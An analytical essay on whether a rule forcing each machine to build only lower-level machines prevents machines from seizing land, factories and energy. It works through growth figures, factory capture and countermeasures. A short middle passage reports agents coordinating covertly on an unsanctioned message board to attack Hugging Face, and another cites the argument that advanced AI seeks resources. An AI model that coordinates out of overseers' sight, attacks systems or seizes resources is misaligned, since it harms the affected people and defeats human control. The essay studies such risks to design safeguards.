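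Hall's molecular designs involve a similar trade-off. A parts fabricator places atoms precisely, but it works in a space smaller than itself and makes only rigid parts. An assembler reaches further than its own length and can push parts together, but is less precise. Hall explains that longer arms are less stiff, so a designer can't easily get both reach and stiffness.

Ranking machines by precision alone can fail because a tool can make something more precise than itself. Sitaker points out that someone who grinds three surfaces against one another, with abrasive between them, can make all three almost perfectly flat without starting with a flat one. The accuracy comes from the movement rather than the shape of the tool. A machine with a low precision score could therefore build one with a high score.

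Suppose designers nevertheless score strength, dexterity and planning from 0 to 10. The safest way to combine the scores is to require every product to score no higher than its builder on any of them and lower on at least one. The total starts at 30 or less and falls by at least 1 in each generation, so a lineage can have at most 30 generations after the first machine. With this rule, designers don't have to decide how much strength is worth how much planning.

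People usually build a machine because it does something better than the machines that made it. If a machine's level also counted speed and strength, the rule would bar a factory that can't move from building a car, and a delicate assembly robot from building a crane.

Designers could relax the rule so that only the total score has to fall. The limit is still 30 generations, but one ability can now increase if the others fall by more. A builder that scores 5 for each ability has a total of 15. It may build a machine that scores 0 for strength, 4 for dexterity and 10 for planning, because the total is 14. That machine has a lower level than its builder but twice the planning score, which is probably not what the designers wanted.

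They could also compare planning first, using dexterity and then strength only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. Planning would then never improve from one generation to the next, but a lineage could last 1,330 generations, because there are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible sets of scores. If strength had no maximum score, each lineage would still end, but there would be no limit on how long it could last, as with a first machine of level ω.

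All these methods depend on accurate scores, and strength is much easier to measure than planning. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher who studies robot ethics, told Science News Explores that people can't give a robot guidelines for everything it will experience. Tests have the same weakness, because a robot may be able to do things that nobody thought to test.

I would expect a single scale to fail for most collections of useful machines.

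Designers can avoid most of these comparisons by using the level only to limit what a machine may build, and setting separate limits on strength, weapons and planning. A crane and a watchmaking robot could then both be level 0 without anyone deciding which is more capable. The armed drone would also be level 0, so designers would have to rely on the weapons limit to control it.

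## Whether unlimited lower-level machines could seize resources

Resource seizure means machines taking and holding land, energy, materials or infrastructure against the will of the people entitled to them. Whether the descending rule prevents this depends on how high a level a machine needs to do it.

Let s be the lowest level at which machines can take and hold resources, alone or in a group, regardless of what directs them. Suppose the highest-level machine is at level 5. If s is 5, only machines that people built can seize anything, because no machine may build another at level 5. If s is 4 or lower, the level-5 machine may build any number of machines that can seize resources. The rule therefore prevents seizure by large numbers of machines only if s is the top level or no machine can seize anything.

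Even if s is the top level, a top-level machine could still seize resources by itself. The rule only lets people control how many such machines exist.

In the example of the factory, its robots and their carts, the site fails the test if carts can block a road by parking across it. Then s is 0, and the rule allows any number of carts.

### Occupying, digging and guarding

A machine can occupy ground, dig up ore or guard a gate without building anything. A level-0 excavator can dig on a neighbour's land as easily as on its owner's. If levels count only how many further generations a machine can start, they don't measure any of these abilities, and s could easily be 0.

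One argument against grey goo is that it would be very hard to build. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology as saying that a goo replicator would need five capabilities, including mobility, in one small package. That argument is weaker against a population under the descending rule, because different machines can have different capabilities. For example, a stationary factory may build mobile excavators that can't build other machines.

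If the first machine is at level 5 and every builder makes one machine a month, there are about 216 million machines after ten years. If each held 100 square metres of land, together they would hold about 21,600 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Wales. After 20 years there would be about 6.8 billion machines, which could hold an area nearly the size of Texas.

The 100 square metres is an assumption, and machines could cause more disruption while occupying less land. A single machine on a railway line can close it, and 216 million machines placed 10 metres apart along roads would stretch 2.16 million kilometres, or 54 times around the Earth.

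But holding ground is harder than taking it, because anyone with a tow truck can remove a parked cart. To hold the road, the carts would have to resist removal or return faster than people could clear them. Large numbers make it easier to return faster. After ten years, the builders in this example add about 290,000 machines a day. If one crew can clear 100 machines a day, about 2,900 crews would have to work every day just to keep the number from rising. A large group of weak machines could therefore hold ground that one of them could not hold alone.

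Freitas and Merkle call a replicator inherently safe only if it can't evolve and doesn't compete with living things for resources. The descending rule limits evolution by keeping lineages short, but it doesn't limit competition for resources.

### Who gives the orders

Millions of carts parked at random would be a nuisance, but taking a port or a power station requires a plan. One top-level machine could make that plan and send each cart a simple instruction, such as to drive to a certain place and stay there.

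One program already directs all of the MIT assembler robots. Their designer, Amira Abdel-Rahman, told Science News Explores that the robots carry out individual steps and have no artificial intelligence. Making the robots simpler would not simplify the program's plan.

Such a machine might seek resources even if nobody had designed it to. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources. The usual reason, given in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is that space, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. The argument applies to the machine that makes the plan, but not to a cart that only follows instructions, because the cart has no goal for the land to serve.

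A person could also order the machines to seize resources. A level-1 factory could build a million level-0 weapons for an invading army without breaking the descending rule. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* warns that factories able to place individual atoms would probably make it easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly and cheaply from a very small manufacturing base. GiveWell treats this as a separate risk from grey goo, and is highly uncertain whether grey goo is possible.

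Machines may also keep taking resources because nobody can tell them to stop. Freitas and Merkle quote *Autofac*, a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick in which automatic factories keep running after a war because the survivors have no way to tell them it is over. Each factory keeps to its own area, but the network has no boundary and continues to use up minerals. The designers made a plausible mistake. They limited each factory and assumed that this limited the network, much as someone might limit each lineage and assume that this limits the population.

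People can disrupt machines controlled from one place by jamming the signals or destroying the machine that sends them. This works well against machines that need a new instruction for every movement, but badly against machines with standing orders to guard a particular spot, because they can carry on without contact.

Coordination also doesn't always require an appointed leader. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August report for the AI evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how OpenAI's software agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. The agents were software, and nobody had ranked them or applied the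 descending rule to them, so the case doesn't test the rule.

### Taking over existing factories

The descending rule restricts what machines may build but doesn't forbid them to seize resources. People may build machines of any level, so they might run a factory that makes level-5 machines. Suppose level-1 robots take over that factory and keep it running. No robot has built anything above its level, yet the factory is producing new level-5 machines without anyone's permission.

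Viruses multiply in a similar way. A virus can't reproduce by itself, but it can enter a cell and make the cell produce more viruses. Freitas and Merkle quote Freeman Dyson's comment that all living creatures constantly fight this kind of hijacking. Dyson wondered whether cells had evolved a form of encryption to protect their vital genes.

If the captured factory makes one level-5 machine a month, it acts like a level-6 builder. After ten years, it and its descendants could number about 4.4 billion, about 20 times the total from a single level-5 machine over the same period. Capturing ten such factories would multiply the figure by about ten.

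Growth would still be slower than exponential, because the machines couldn't build more factories of this kind. A factory that makes level-5 machines would have to be at level 6 or higher, so there can't be more of these factories than people have built. But if machines captured an entire group of factories that can make all of one another's equipment, and could run it without people, they could build more factories and grow exponentially.

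Running a factory is much harder than blocking its gate. The machines would need electricity, materials, spare parts and the passwords to the control system, and they would have to repair whatever broke. Carts might be able to occupy a car plant, but they couldn't make cars there. Machines may therefore need to be of a much higher level to use a captured factory than to hold a field.

Designers could extend the rule by counting whatever operates a factory as the builder of everything the factory makes. A level-1 robot could then use a captured factory only to build level-0 machines. But this works only if the robot or the factory can tell who is operating the factory and refuse a forbidden job. A more practical safeguard might be for the factory to require a new code from a person before starting each top-level machine. Robots that seized the factory would still need the codes, which people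 could keep somewhere else.

The nanotechnology guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft recommend encrypted instructions. They also recommend routing control signals through the whole machine so that no part works independently, which would make a stolen part of a factory hard to use.

Designers would also need to protect machines that can't copy themselves. In Hall's nanofactory example for the Foresight Institute, the factory that couldn't copy itself was the more useful one to steal.

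### How much time slower growth gives

How much extra time the slower growth gives people to respond depends mainly on the number of levels.

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. At 100 square metres each, about 1.49 trillion machines could hold all of it. The table shows how long a population would take to reach that number if it started with one machine and every builder made one machine a month.

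| Level of the first machine | Time to reach 1.49 trillion machines |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 144,000 years |
| 3 | about 1,730 years |
| 5 | about 59 years |
| 10 | about 6 years |
| 20 | about 32 months |
| No level limit | about 28 months |

The calculation ignores wear, shortages and any human response, so these figures are not forecasts. On its assumptions, the rule gives an enormous amount of time with two or three levels and almost none with 20.

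Machines could do serious harm with far less land. It would take ten million machines to hold 1,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Greater London. With no level limit, the population would reach ten million in about 16 months. Growth to that size would take just over five years from a level-5 machine and about 373 years from a level-2 factory.

But it takes 373 years only because there is one factory and its robots are slow. If each robot built 100 carts a month, the time would fall to about 37 years. If people also started with 1,000 factories, it would fall to about 14 months. The descending rule does not limit how many top-level machines people may build, so a company could start with a thousand factories.

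If there are few levels, slower growth is therefore a good reason to doubt that one machine could overrun the world. It is a much weaker reason if an owner has already built many factories.

### Stopping the builders

In the level-5 example, people could destroy the first machine, and its descendants would have no permitted way to replace it.

Destroying the level-5 machine helps more if people do it early. If they destroy it after one year, there are about 88 million machines after ten years instead of 216 million. If they wait ten years, there are about 6.56 billion machines after 20 years instead of 6.78 billion, a reduction of only 3%. In those ten years the machine has built about 120 level-4 machines, whose descendants account for almost all the growth.

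If machines wear out, however, losing the top machine eventually ends the whole population, level by level. But this could take decades, during which the machines could keep any resources they had seized.

People could instead try to stop every builder, which would stop all growth at once. They wouldn't have to find the level-0 machines. In the same example, there are about 1,240 builders after one year and 8.9 million after ten.

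Suppose people can disable 1,000 builders a day. If they start after one year, when the population is gaining only about 12 builders a day, they could disable all of them in less than two days. After ten years, the population is gaining about 9,700 a day, and people who disabled builders in no particular order would fall further behind every day. Growth passes 1,000 builders a day after about 56 months, and from then on they could not keep up this way.

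People would do better to disable the highest-level machines first. After ten years there are 7,321 machines at levels 3, 4 and 5, which people could disable in about a week. Nothing could then build another level-2 machine, and disabling the roughly 288,000 that already existed would take less than ten months. After that, nothing could build another level-1 machine, but disabling the roughly ten million that existed would take nearly 28 years, during which they could build more than 1.6 billion level-0 machines.

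The work would be slow, but it would end, because people would never have to return to a level they had cleared. This is an advantage of the descending rule. If all the machines could copy themselves, a single one that people missed could restart the whole population, whereas a missed level-1 machine could only go on building one level-0 machine a month.

People can work from the top down only if they know where the high-level machines are and can recognise them. The nanotechnology guidelines recommend that replicating systems keep audit trails, which would help if they included machines built after the seizure began.

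If the builders depended on a central transmitter, people could stop all 8.9 million at once by shutting it down. But machines might seize the transmitter, so people would need a way to shut it down from outside.

Stopping the builders doesn't return any land. After ten years, there would still be about 207 million level-0 machines, holding about 20,700 square kilometres on the earlier assumption of 100 square metres each. But with no new machines being built, the 2,900 clearing crews that could previously only stop the number from rising could remove the remaining machines in about two years.

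Freitas and Merkle are confident that people could cope even with harmful machines that copy themselves. They note that humanity has always lived with things that replicate, from bacteria to horses, and depends on many of them for food and medicine. They argue that every defence against harmful living replicators has a mechanical counterpart that should work at least as well. Machines under the descending rule should be easier to control than pests in one respect, because most of them can't reproduce. But machines, unlike rats and locusts, might follow a common plan, so experience with pests is better evidence that people could control the machines' numbers than that they could stop an organised seizure.

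### Shortages of materials, energy and parts

A population of machines that keeps growing will eventually run short of some resource. Whether this happens before the machines can seize anything important depends on how much they need.

If each machine weighs 100 kilograms, the 216 million machines would weigh 21.6 million tonnes, as much as about 14 million cars of 1.5 tonnes each. Vehicle makers produced that many vehicles in less than two months of 2025. At that rate, they would need more than a thousand years to produce vehicles weighing as much as the 1.49 trillion machines needed to hold all the Earth's land. A shortage of materials might therefore protect most of the world's land but not a particular region.

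Energy is similar. If each machine used 100 watts on average, 216 million of them would need 21.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large power stations. They might not have to take any power stations, because each machine's 100 square metres of land could hold solar panels. Even in a cloudy country, these could supply about 2 kilowatts on average, 20 times what the machine would use, though someone or something would first have to make the panels.

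How a shortage limits machines depends on its cause. No machine can obtain a mineral that has run out, but a machine that can break into a locked warehouse can take the minerals stored there. If people limit the number of machines by controlling supplies, the limit holds only while people keep control of those supplies.

Parts that only people can make are safer than ordinary materials. If a robot seizes a store of a million motors and each machine needs one, the robots can complete at most a million more machines. To build more, they would have to capture the motor factory and be able to run it.

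Controlling fuel would limit what machines can seize much better than controlling parts, because it also affects machines that already exist. The nanotechnology guidelines suggest making machines depend completely on a single fuel that doesn't exist in nature. Machines that seized a forest or a mine would find none there, and without deliveries, both the builders and the machines holding land would eventually stop. However, people would have to keep supplying fuel to every machine they wanted to use, including those in places that are hard to reach.

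### How many robots there are and what they can do

The examples so far assume that robots build other robots at a steady rate for years. In reality, there are far fewer robots, and people manage the factories that make them.

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), about five million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. The 216 million machines in the example are about 43 times the number in use, and installing them at 600,000 a year would take 360 years.

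The number in use grew by 9% in 2025, whereas in the level-5 example it is still growing by about 4% a month after ten years. The federation expects installations to rise steadily, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, but far more slowly than in the example.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026), which carries the federation's figures for robots used outside factories, reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025. Most current uses are specialised, and many need a person to operate the robot remotely. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many of these robots weren't doing productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others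 to collect training data for AI models. Carmakers were testing humanoids in their plants, but only a few or a few dozen at a time.

This could change quickly. The same article cites a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. That would be an increase of more than 170 times from 2025 to 2030, though the market has very little history on which to base a forecast.

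Simple robots are already much more numerous. Suppliers in the federation's sample sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. They also sold about 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly for household tasks. At that rate, people would buy 216 million consumer robots in a little over six years. Cheap machines could therefore reach numbers on the scale of the example, even without robots that build robots.

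Yet 34 million household robots a year don't threaten anyone's land. A robot vacuum cleaner can't climb a kerb, and its owner can pick it up. This is good evidence that the lowest-level machines can be too weak to be a threat, however many there are. But the vacuum cleaner is harmless because it can do so little, not because it is at level 0.

Numbers make up for some weaknesses better than others. A thousand small diggers can move as much earth as one large excavator, and a thousand carts can block more roads than one. But a thousand vacuum cleaners can't open a locked door if none of them can turn a handle. To find s, designers would have to ask which tasks a large group could do that a single machine couldn't, rather than test one machine and multiply the result.

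Designers would find it hard to make every low-level machine incapable of seizing resources, because the abilities used in seizure are often the reason for building the machine. A mining robot has to dig, a delivery robot has to travel on public roads, and a security robot that can keep people out of its owner's warehouse can also keep them out of a stolen one. Removing these abilities from every level below the top would make the lower-level machines safe but much less useful.

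Restricting where a machine can work takes away less of its usefulness. Most industrial robots are arms fixed to the floor, which can weld or lift all day but cannot occupy anything outside their reach. A mining robot could run on rails or draw its power through a cable, so that it could dig only where people had put the rails or cable. Such robots could still fail the test if other machines could lay rails or move cables, so that work would have to be done only by people.
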